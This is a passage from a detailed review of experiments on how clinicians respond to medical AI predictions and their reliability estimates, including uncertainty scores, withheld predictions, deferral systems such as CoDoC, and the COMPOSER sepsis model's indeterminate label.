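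Clinicians saw the explanation and the confidence together in the last phase, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Trust scores also don't measure what clinicians decide. The closest evidence on decisions is that clinicians agreed with wrong diagnoses 63.0% of the time in the second phase and 67.9% in the third. That increase could be chance, but it gives no sign that explanations and confidence together helped clinicians reject wrong diagnoses, even though they raised trust by about 17.5%.

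### Errors that come with a reassuring score

Clinicians sometimes accept a wrong prediction because the reliability estimate is wrong too. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) developed a score that rises when a network cannot reconstruct the parts of the input that matter most to its prediction. On images of blood cells, the score separated wrong classifications from right ones with an AUROC of 0.93. They then showed five medical experts nine images each, with the network's prediction and the score.

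| Prediction | Score | Images | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Low uncertainty | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong | High uncertainty | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong | Low uncertainty | 3 | 15 |

The experts accepted 12 of the 30 wrong predictions (40%). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that uncertainty scores alone cannot prevent overconfidence in a model. But in 15 of the 30 cases, the score marked the wrong prediction as reliable, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 12 acceptances were among them. If all 12 were, the experts rejected every wrong prediction that came with a warning, and the score worked as well as it could. If only half were, the experts largely ignored the score. The study also had no group that worked without scores, so the experts might have accepted more or fewer wrong predictions unaided.

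The study does point to a risk that developers can overlook, which is that the absence of a flag may reassure clinicians when the model is wrong. In the previous section's example, a flag marked 90 of a model's 150 errors and missed 60. If clinicians would notice 40% of the errors without any flag, they would catch 60. With the flag, if they notice 70% of the marked errors and still notice 40% of the unmarked ones, they catch 63 and 24, for a total of 87. If they notice only 20% of the unmarked errors because the absence of a flag reassures them, the total is 75, and the flag's benefit falls from 27 additional errors caught to 15. An experiment therefore has to count the errors clinicians notice separately for flagged and unflagged predictions.

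After the experts had answered, Wang and colleagues showed them which parts of the cell contributed most to the uncertainty. The experts' confidence tended to rise when the prediction was right and fall when it was wrong and had a high uncertainty score. The effect was mixed in the 15 responses to wrong predictions with a low score. In four of these, the expert became more confident in a wrong answer because the explanation matched their own doubts about the cell. Evidently, a sensible explanation of why a prediction is uncertain can make the prediction more convincing.

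Reasons written by a language model carry the same risk. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study that Jiyoung Song and colleagues published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from one of two models. GPT-5, which worked from a radiologist's written description of the images, was right 76% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o, which worked from the images.

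Better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion and more likely to accept a wrong one, with odds 1.71 times as high. In one case, the patient had a rare tumour, a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma and described the scan persuasively. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. More expert readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The citations in the dermatology study from the first section may have had the same effect as better-written reasons.

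In the study, higher model confidence was associated with 3.82 times the odds of "adequate interaction" between reader and model. If half of the interactions were adequate at a lower confidence, the share at the higher confidence would be 79%. The association was weaker among experts. It is not proof that showing confidence helps, because AuntMinnie does not report that the readers could see it. If they couldn't, the explanation may be that confident suggestions were right more often, and a reader who already has the right answer needs no special judgement to keep it when the model agrees.

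### Uncertain predictions that made radiologists worse

The largest of these experiments, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of showing radiologists an AI system's probability for each finding. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. Sometimes they saw only the image, and at other times they also saw the patient's history, the AI's probabilities, or both. They gave their own probability that each finding was present and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

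The AI system, with an AUROC of 0.85, did better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own reading would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists could see the predictions, their answers were 18.3% closer to the AI system's but no more accurate on average, whereas seeing the patient's history brought their answers 4.0% closer to the specialists'.

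The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the AI system gave a finding a very low probability, its prediction made radiologists more accurate. When the probability was mid-range, radiologists did worse than without the prediction, both in their own probability estimates and in their treatment decisions. Predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

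The AI system's probability is a predicted risk, not a separate reliability estimate. Still, a probability near 50% favors neither answer, so a radiologist should rely on her own reading. The radiologists instead moved their assessments towards the system's probability.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the same radiologist read the same patient with and without the AI system. The results held when the researchers changed how they combined the specialists' opinions or used only the cases on which the specialists were clear. The radiologists worked remotely on past cases, which many of them also do in their jobs. The main weakness is that the specialists may also have been wrong, since most of these findings have no definitive test.

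### Counting the same evidence twice

To find out why the radiologists lost accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues compared their answers with Bayes' rule, using this equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of a prediction is how many times more common it is among patients with the finding than among those without it. A perfect reasoner gives full weight to both the AI prediction (b = 1) and her own reading (d = 1), and calculates the prediction's strength after allowing for what she already knows from the X-ray. The radiologists instead gave the AI prediction less weight than their own reading (b < d) and treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

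The researchers prove that giving the AI prediction too little weight wastes information but cannot make decisions worse than having no prediction. Treating the prediction as independent of the clinician's own information, however, can make decisions worse than they would be without the prediction.

Suppose 10% of patients have some lung condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, but the patient's history accounts for it, so she puts the probability at 10%. The AI system has only the image and gives 40%. Taken alone, this prediction raises the odds sixfold, from 0.11 to 0.67. But most of that increase comes from the shadow she has already considered. If the prediction adds only enough information to multiply her odds by 1.5, the right answer is 14%. If she counts the shadow twice, she arrives at 40%. If she also gives the AI system half the proper weight, she arrives at 21%, which is still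 too high.

In this example, a prediction of 40% is a strong warning because the condition is uncommon, even though the number looks like an expression of doubt. A prediction near zero does less harm because most patients don't have the condition, so a radiologist who lowers her estimate usually makes it more accurate.

Danish doctors made the same mistake under simpler conditions. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. In one part, the doctors judged three written cases of possible urinary infection after seeing a urine dipstick result and an AI tool's prediction, which always agreed. The researchers told some doctors that the tool had used the dipstick result, and others that it had not. Doctors in the first group should have changed their minds less, since the dipstick result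 added little or nothing to the tool's prediction.

Both groups changed their estimates by the same amount. If the first group had reasoned correctly, their change would have been 7.3 percentage points smaller, and the data rule out a difference between the groups of more than about 3 points. Every decision screen reminded those doctors that the tool's prediction included the dipstick. The mistake also affected treatment. In comparable cases, doctors prescribed almost twice as many antibiotics when a redundant positive dipstick accompanied a positive AI prediction as when they saw the prediction alone.

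This result matters for the design of reliability displays because many reliability estimates repeat information already in the prediction. For example, the leukaemia model CLL-TIM bases both its risk and its confidence on the same average probability, so a doctor who sees "high risk" and "high confidence" together may count them as two pieces of evidence. This is an inference, since Huang and colleagues tested a dipstick rather than a confidence score, but the doctors in their survey failed to discount the overlap even when shown a reminder.

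### Distrust of the machine

Clinicians may ignore reliability estimates simply because many of them distrust AI. The main part of the Danish survey tested this. For each of six cases, doctors estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative test result, and then estimated again. Some doctors, chosen at random, were told that the results came from a dipstick, and others that they came from an AI tool. Both tests were described as having a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity (the share of uninfected patients who test negative) of 60%.

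Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI prediction. Much of the gap came from doctors who hardly used the AI prediction. About 34% of doctors in the AI group changed their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

When asked what they had considered, doctors who ignored the tool tended to say that they distrusted it or could not see how it reached its result. Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or say that it had more data than they did. Nobody mentioned legal liability, but lawsuits against doctors are rare in Denmark, and the answer might be different in the United States. Doctors who used the tool were no younger than the others and prescribed no differently, but their clinics held more consultations by email and video.

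A reliability estimate can do little for someone who ignores the prediction, but the survey found some evidence that doctors respond to stated reliability. In the part with two results, doctors who saw an AI tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% changed their estimates more than those who saw the less accurate version. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on advice from AI that also re-analyses the radiologists' data, similarly suggests that people give AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate, although they gave it too little weight in both datasets.

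Distrust cannot explain everything, though. Only 16% of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment thought the AI system was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. They had seen its performance figures and 50 examples of its output, and had passed a comprehension test before starting. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference to how the predictions affected them. They trusted the system enough to move towards its predictions, which was a problem when those predictions were uncertain. More trust does not solve the problem either, since in the melanoma experiment trust rose without any clear gain in accuracy.

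The Danish survey used only written cases and a hypothetical tool that gave yes-or-no answers, with the same accuracy figure for every patient. It therefore measured how doctors respond to a tool's advice and stated accuracy, but not how they would respond if the reliability estimate varied from patient to patient.

### Not knowing what the figure means

Clinicians may see a correct figure and still not know how to use it. In the Danish survey, a negative result was stronger evidence than a positive one, because infected patients were twice as likely as uninfected ones to get a positive result (80% against 40%), but uninfected patients were three times as likely as infected ones to get a negative result (60% against 20%). The next table applies these figures to a patient with a 50% probability of infection before the test, using the average responses that Huang and colleagues estimated.

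| Result | Correct new probability | Typical estimate after a dipstick | Typical estimate after an AI prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

After a positive or negative dipstick result, the doctors' estimates were close to correct. They raised their estimates by 15 points after a positive AI prediction and lowered them by 15 points after a negative one, as though the two results were equally informative. This pattern also held among doctors who used the tool. They responded to a positive AI prediction as strongly as to a positive dipstick, so general distrust does not explain it.

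The doctors had the sensitivity and specificity of both the dipstick and the new tool. The researchers think the doctors had also learned that a negative dipstick test for white blood cells helps to rule out infection, but had no such rule for the new tool. The doctors' responses to positive and negative results were almost identical in size, which suggests that general caution was not the reason, because caution should have weakened their response to negative results.

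The mistake affects patients' treatment. Doctors who had intended to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the tool's threshold so that positive and negative results are about equally informative, because doctors already treat them that way.

A "low confidence" label has the same weakness, but worse, because it gives no number. In the previous section's example, 45% of flagged predictions were wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. A clinician who sees only the label might think that flagged predictions are nearly always wrong, or hardly ever. A hospital that has tested its flag can print the error rate next to it: "Of 100 past predictions with this label, 45 were wrong." Clinicians would then be spared the step that the Danish doctors got wrong,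 but none of these experiments tested such a label.

### Whether practice helps

Most of these clinicians had never used the system, so practice might improve their judgement. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists who used an AI system in their ordinary work to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists' disagreement with the system fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

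The researchers say that either learning or automation bias could produce this pattern. Radiologists will disagree with the system less if they learn when it is right, but also if they stop checking its output. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to see whether disagreement decreases mostly in cases where the system is right.

The radiologists accepted the system's negative results more readily than its positive ones. But when they overruled a negative result and diagnosed a clot, follow-up scans were more likely to confirm their judgement than when they rejected a positive result. This suggests that their judgement was still useful, and that a display that discouraged them from overruling a confident "no clot" could prevent some of their most useful decisions.

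### Choosing a format

Developers can show reliability as a percentage, a range, a list of possible answers, a label or a phrase. The experiments cover only part of this choice:

| Format | Clinicians who used it | What happened | What the comparison was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each finding | 227 radiologists | Mid-scale probabilities lowered accuracy | With and without the probabilities |
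| Histogram | 15 pharmacists | More caution, slightly lower overall accuracy | Random assignment to plain advice |
| Confidence with an explanation | 116 clinicians diagnosing skin lesions | Trust did not vary with confidence | Earlier phase without either |
| Uncertainty score | 5 blood cell experts | 12 of 30 wrong predictions accepted | None |
| Yes-or-no result with a stated accuracy | 372 Danish doctors | Too little response to negative results | Random assignment to a dipstick |

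Only the pharmacy experiment randomly assigned clinicians to get the same advice with or without a separate reliability estimate. None of the experiments compared two formats of the same estimate, so they cannot show whether an interval works better than a percentage, or a prediction set better than a label. A trial could test this with the design used in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised comparison of explanation formats in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases.

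Developers have only general reasoning to guide their use of intervals and prediction sets. A doctor shown an interval must work out whether it should change the decision, and the Danish doctors' trouble with sensitivity suggests that many would not manage this without help. A short prediction set is easier to act on, but when the set contains both "sepsis" and "no sepsis", it would be clearer to state that the model's result is inconclusive.

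Words can express probability less clearly than numbers. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave their own answers on a scale labelled with phrases from radiology reports. "Highly unlikely" meant a probability below 10%, and "very unlikely" meant 10% to 30%. Few people would guess from the words which of the two is lower, or by how much. The radiologists could see on the screen where each phrase belonged on the scale, but a clinician who sees only a phrase beside a prediction doesn't have that guide.

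The design can reasonably start from clinicians' own preferences. Lester and colleagues cite interviews in which pathologists said they weigh a colleague's second opinion by what they know of that colleague's strengths and weaknesses, and that they need to know an AI tool equally well. They also cite a review of 24 studies in which users preferred clean, simple displays.

However, clinicians' preferences are a poor test of whether a display works. In earlier design sessions, pharmacists asked for the histogram because they wanted to see the probability of each possible drug, but the pharmacists who used it were slightly less accurate overall than those given plain advice. More than 75% of the Danish doctors thought it important to see the dipstick result separately from the AI prediction that included it, but seeing both led them to count the result twice.

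The timing of the advice also matters. A hospital might ask clinicians to record their own opinion first, so that the AI system cannot sway it. Lester and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which veterinary radiologists trusted an AI system less and agreed with it less when its advice came after their own decision, whether the advice was right or wrong. Delaying the advice therefore reduced reliance in general, much as the histogram increased caution in general. A hospital that wants clinicians to tell good advice from bad needs to do more than delay it.

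Showing clinicians why a prediction is doubtful is more promising, when the reason points to something they can check. Wang and colleagues give the example of an older man whom a model wrongly classed as having lung cancer. Their method traced much of the uncertainty to the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said that the yes-or-no entry was not enough and that the doctor must know how much the man smoked. A doctor can ask the patient that in a minute, but could not tell what to ask from the overall uncertainty score of 0.916. If the software cannot identify anything to check, the chest X-ray results suggest that showing an uncertain prediction may be worse than withholding it.

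## What happens when unreliable predictions are withheld

Software can withhold a doubtful prediction and leave the clinician to decide without it, an approach called selective prediction. Most estimates of its benefit assume that clinicians who are told a prediction was withheld will decide as if there were no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians and found it only partly true.

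### When a model should abstain

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) trace the theory of withholding predictions to a 1970 paper in which C. K. Chow compares the penalty for a wrong answer with the penalty for giving none. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, a well-calibrated model should answer "ill" when the risk of illness is above 90%, answer "healthy" when it is below 10%, and abstain in between.

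Chow's rule ignores how well the person who takes over will do. Later work on "learning to defer" includes this, so the model hands over a patient only when

P(clinician is right | patient's data) > P(model is right | patient's data)

If a model is right for 60% of patients of a certain type, it should decide those cases when clinicians are right for 55% of them and defer to clinicians when they are right for 70%.

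Developers usually estimate clinicians' accuracy from decisions made without a model. Suppose the model in the earlier example of 1,000 predictions decides the 800 unflagged cases alone, making 60 errors, and hands the other 200 to clinicians. If clinicians are right on 75% of those, they make 50 errors, for a total of 110, compared with 150 for the model alone. But if learning that the model has abstained lowers their accuracy to 68%, they make 64 errors, for a total of 124, and about a third of the expected improvement disappears.

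### Simulations that assume clinicians don't change

Google's CoDoC decides whether to accept an AI system's reading of a medical image or send the image to clinicians. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) trained it on past cases, using only the AI system's confidence score, the clinicians' reading and the true diagnosis. CoDoC estimates whether the AI system or the clinicians are more accurate at each confidence score, and defers to the clinicians where they are. The developer can choose how much weight to give missed disease and false alarms.

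The team tested CoDoC in a simulation using mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. Compared with the usual system of two readers and an arbitrator, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% while finding as many cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. But for each deferred mammogram, the simulation used the decision radiologists had made years earlier without the AI system, so it could not show how they would have read a mammogram they knew CoDoC had deferred. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), Google called the research "purely theoretical".

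Deferral also fails to help when clinicians aren't better than the model on any identifiable group of cases. CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Even training CoDoC on the test answers produced almost no improvement for the two strongest systems.

Jabbour and colleagues cite other simulations that rest on the same assumption, including *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023), which concerns acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition.

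*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) used emergency department records to simulate doctors working with an AI system, while a second model hid predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain. The simulated doctors accepted every visible warning for certain patients, such as the elderly, and 20% of warnings for the rest. They changed their minds only when the AI system rated a patient as sicker than they had. When the AI system was more accurate than the doctors, the doctors did better using it with some predictions hidden than working alone.

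Under these rules, a simulated doctor who sees no prediction keeps the original decision, so the simulation cannot reproduce the problem Jabbour and colleagues found, that hiding a prediction can make doctors less worried about a patient. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals would need more research on how hiding predictions affects clinicians' trust and decisions.

### An experiment on patients with respiratory failure

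Jabbour and colleagues used the records of 45 patients with acute respiratory failure. Each could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none. The clinicians saw the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses.

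Each clinician judged nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all three of the model's scores and 134 to see only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the hidden scores. The model was wrong about at least one condition in three of these six cases.

The researchers used the correct diagnoses, rather than an algorithm, to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The right ones made up about 11% of those hidden and were included to imitate an imperfect detector. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians respond to withheld predictions when the detector is far better than a hospital could expect.

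These are the results for the predictions that the researchers had selected for hiding:

| | Without AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, among patients without it | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
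| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

In an earlier version of the analysis, diagnostic accuracy was 66%, 56% and 64%, the same pattern. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap, partly because some patients were much harder to diagnose than others. But after allowing for differences between patients and clinicians, the drop in accuracy when clinicians saw wrong predictions is unlikely to be due to chance.

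Withholding the predictions almost restored diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome chosen in advance. But compared with no AI, missed diagnoses rose by 18% in relative terms and missed treatments by 35%. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians missed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong advice, so hiding it helped by reducing unnecessary treatments.

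The increase in missed treatments is weaker evidence than the fall in accuracy from wrong advice. It was one of several outcomes the team tested. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. A third group that worked without AI throughout would have ruled this out.

### How equal accuracy can hide more missed disease

Suppose clinicians assess 100 patients who have a condition and 100 who do not, and make diagnostic errors at the rates Jabbour and colleagues measured.

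| | Missed disease | False alarms | All errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 39 | 28 | 67 | 66.5% |
| Prediction shown | 44 | 44 | 88 | 56% |
| Prediction withheld | 46 | 21 | 67 | 66.5% |

Accuracy is the same with the predictions withheld as without AI, but withholding leaves seven more patients undiagnosed and gives seven fewer a false diagnosis. If a missed case is four times as harmful as a false alarm, withholding causes less total harm than showing the wrong predictions (205 units compared with 220), but more than having no AI for these cases (184). Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment in respiratory failure.

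The model did help when its predictions were right and visible. In those cases, correct treatment decisions rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group that had some predictions hidden. A hospital has to weigh this gain against the additional missed treatments.

### Why clinicians may have missed more disease

Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found nothing. They would then diagnose the hidden condition less often, missing more cases but making fewer false diagnoses. Missed diagnoses rose by 7 percentage points and false ones fell by 7, which fits this explanation. The treatment results fit it less well, because missed treatments rose by 11 points while unnecessary ones hardly changed.

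Before continuing, clinicians in this group had to select the correct meaning of the message, which was that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but clinicians can answer correctly and still be reassured by a blank score.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool in practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. Those who had used one may have been better at interpreting a missing prediction, but the difference between the groups was much smaller for missed diagnoses, which rose by 8 and 5 points respectively. The clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

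The conditions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the hidden one. If the software rates pneumonia as likely and hides its score for heart failure, a doctor may accept pneumonia as the whole explanation. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that a plausible AI suggestion can make clinicians less likely to consider alternatives. Distraction and a misread message would both reduce diagnoses of the hidden condition, so researchers cannot distinguish them by overall error rates. They could instead compare patients for whom the model rated another condition as likely with those for whom it did not. A misread message should increase missed diagnoses in both groups, but distraction should do so mainly in the first.

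A third possibility is that the message made clinicians hesitate. On a four-point scale, they rated the difficulty of cases at an average of 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.27 with some withheld. A doctor who suspects heart failure but feels less sure may put off giving diuretics, which could explain why missed treatments rose more than missed diagnoses. However, the change in ratings was small, and the researchers did not test whether it led to the missed treatments.

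### When the message improved decisions

Bondi and colleagues found the opposite effect with wildlife photographs. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images that an AI system had deferred, 20 in each of four formats. The researchers chose images so that the system's prediction was wrong for half of them.

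| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information from the AI system | 58.4% |
| A message that the system had deferred | 61.9% |
| The system's prediction | About 56.5% |
| Both | About 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues published. If people had responded to the message as though there were no AI system, the first two figures would have been equal. Instead, the message improved accuracy by 3.5 points. The researchers suspect that participants realised the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long people took.

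Showing the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when it was wrong and raised it by 5.1 when it was right. Correct predictions had less room to help because people already tended to agree with them. The average loss depends on how often the system is right on deferred images. In ordinary use, it would have been right on 57.7% of them instead of 50%, and by the same figures the average loss from showing its prediction would shrink from 1.8 points to 0.7.

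The images the system got wrong were also harder for people. Without seeing its predictions, they correctly classified 66.3% of the images it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study showed a similar gap, making correct treatment decisions in 76% of cases where the model was right and 62% where it was wrong. A simulation that assigns clinicians their usual accuracy on deferred cases will therefore overstate the benefit of withholding predictions.

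The wildlife task differs from the clinical one in ways that could explain the opposite results. Participants had one question per image, so no other predictions could distract them, and they had no treatment to withhold. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. A hospital cannot assume that an abstention message will make its clinicians either more or less careful.

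### What the message should say

The phrase "the model defers to you" doesn't explain why the prediction is missing or indicate how likely the condition is. A clearer message might read, "No reliable estimate for heart failure. This is not a negative result. Of 100 past patients with this message, 40 had heart failure." The figure has to come from the hospital's own records. It should show how often patients had the condition rather than how often the model was right, since the clinician cannot see the prediction. Neither experiment compared wordings, so a hospital would need to test this one.

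Hiding a prediction without any message is riskier than hiding it with one, because the clinician may think that the software is still working, or that it found no reason for an alert. The sepsis system COMPOSER avoids this by labelling such cases indeterminate.

Reminding clinicians to consider a condition whose prediction is withheld may not be enough. Jabbour and colleagues' survey already required clinicians to rate all three conditions, and they still missed more disease. On a busy ward with no such form, the increase in missed disease could be larger.

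### Hiding one prediction or all of them

If the visible predictions distract clinicians, one solution is to hide all three whenever one is unreliable. Suppose the model is wrong about one of a patient's conditions and right about the other two. The accuracy figures from the experiment give a rough comparison, on the assumption that clinicians who see no predictions decide as they would without AI:

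| | Wrong prediction | Two right predictions | Correct treatment decisions out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show all | 50% | 81% each | 2.12 |
| Hide the wrong one | 55% | 83% each | 2.21 |
| Hide all | 62% | 76% each | 2.14 |

Hiding only the wrong prediction leads to correct decisions most often, because clinicians can still use the two correct ones. Hiding all three may still be better if the unreliable prediction concerns the most dangerous condition, since it might avoid the increase in missed treatments. A hospital should test both designs, because the differences are small and the experiment did not test hiding all the predictions specifically to prevent distraction.

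### What a real detector would change

A real detector hides many more right predictions than the 11% in the experiment. Withholding a right prediction has a cost, because the clinician loses good advice. If withholding a wrong prediction improves accuracy by G points and withholding a right one reduces it by L, abstention improves average accuracy only when the share of hidden predictions that are wrong is greater than

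L / (G + L)

| Decision | G | L | Share that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of respiratory failure | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Diagnosis of respiratory failure | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| Finding animals in photographs | 8.7 | 5.1 | 37% |

For respiratory failure, L is clinicians' accuracy when shown correct predictions minus their accuracy without AI. If the abstention message itself lowers accuracy by another 7 points, as it may have done for treatments, L rises to 12 points and the required share rises to about 70%.

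Many flags would not meet these requirements. In the example with 1,000 predictions, 45% of the flagged ones were wrong. In the prostate study by Olsson and colleagues, the model would have been wrong on at most 8% of the flagged biopsies. Withholding could still make sense there, because flagged biopsies went to an expert pathologist. If the same clinician decides either way and flagging leads to no second opinion or further test, a hospital may do better to show the prediction.

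A real detector would also miss some wrong predictions, and clinicians may trust those more because the software did not hide them. Jabbour and colleagues could not measure this effect because they hid every wrong prediction from the second group. Their method also worked equally well for all patient groups, while real detectors can work better for some than for others.

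## Routing patients by reliability in hospitals and screening programmes

A hospital can use the reliability estimate to choose who handles a case, whereas withholding a prediction usually leaves the same clinician to decide without it. Software might clear patients with high-confidence predictions and send the rest to a nurse, a specialist or a second model. The leukaemia trial that admits only patients with high-confidence CLL-TIM predictions works on this principle. Nobody has to interpret a confidence score, which clinicians in the experiments often did badly. But patients with high-confidence predictions get less human attention, even when the prediction is wrong.

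### How COMPOSER recognises unfamiliar data

COMPOSER estimates every hour whether a patient in an emergency department or intensive care unit is about to develop sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues designed it to run a conformal check first, to see whether the patient's data look familiar:

1. Reduce the weight of each vital sign and laboratory result according to its age, and condense all the results into a short list of numbers.
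2. Compare this list with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
3. For each collection, calculate the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new one.
4. If that share is 5% or less for both collections, label the hour "indeterminate" and give no prediction. Otherwise, calculate the risk of sepsis.

Suppose each collection holds 1,000 examples. If 30 of the septic examples and 20 of the non-septic ones are at least as unusual as the new patient, the shares are 3% and 2%, and COMPOSER gives no prediction. If 200 of the non-septic examples were at least as unusual, the patient would resemble people without sepsis closely enough for COMPOSER to calculate a risk.

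The team excluded past patients' examples from storage if they had too much missing data or too large a prediction error. It set these limits so that a missed case of sepsis counted for more than a false alarm. To pass the check, a patient therefore has to resemble people whose records were fairly complete and for whom the model had worked. This makes the check similar to a combination of density and local fit.

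The team tested COMPOSER on records from two American hospital systems, with over 6 million hourly predictions. It labelled about 20% of hours indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with sepsis. Each label applies to a single hour, so a patient whose blood results are missing at two o'clock may get a prediction at three. In a typical test group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant hour labelled indeterminate.

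### Fewer false alarms, for unclear reasons

Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with an ordinary neural network at a hospital system that had supplied no training data. In intensive care, false alarms fell by 85%, from 0.296 to 0.043 per patient per hour. On a 20-bed unit, that is a drop from about six false alarms an hour to about one. In the emergency department, they fell by 78%. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute reductions of 77% to 85% to the indeterminate label.

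The comparison cannot show that the label caused the drop in false alarms, because COMPOSER also handles old measurements differently from the ordinary network. The drop may also be too large for the label alone to explain. In intensive care, COMPOSER produced about 25 fewer false alarms per 100 patient-hours and rejected 25 to 28 of every 100 non-septic hours. The label could explain the whole drop only if nearly every rejected hour would otherwise have produced a false alarm.

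The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The share of alarms that were correct was almost the same for COMPOSER (24.3%) and the ordinary network (23.0%). If false alarms fell by 85% while this share barely changed, correct alarms would have fallen by about 84%. They cannot have fallen that far, because COMPOSER still detected 79% of septic hours. Alarms were probably counted differently for the false-alarm reduction and the share of correct alarms, so this comparison does not give a hospital good reason to expect 85% fewer false alarms.

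The developers also write that "it is not readily obvious how these indeterminate cases should be treated differently" from cases with a low risk score. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and by the amount of missing data, and giving different advice for each type. For example, a patient with many missing results might need more blood tests. They also suggest watching the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate cases for signs that the model needs updating.

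### Deaths from sepsis before and after COMPOSER

Two emergency departments at UC San Diego began using COMPOSER in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the previous two years with 1,152 from the next five months.

When a patient's score passed the threshold, the nurse who opened the chart saw an alert with the main reasons for it. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that she would notify a doctor immediately. Because the alert appeared only in an open chart, the team chose nurses, who open charts often. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and may miss the alert.

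There were about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and left the chart without answering in only 5.9%. These are good figures for a hospital alert, and nurses seem to have taken the warnings seriously.

In the five months after the launch, 9.5% of the patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted 11.4%, so deaths were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5 points), equivalent to 22 more survivors. Staff also completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments and tests for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

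More than half of the apparent reduction in deaths depends on the model's estimate that the death rate would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. The actual rate fell by only 0.8 points from 10.3% before the launch, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The predicted rise is plausible, because the five months ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But if the estimate was too high, the apparent reduction is too large.

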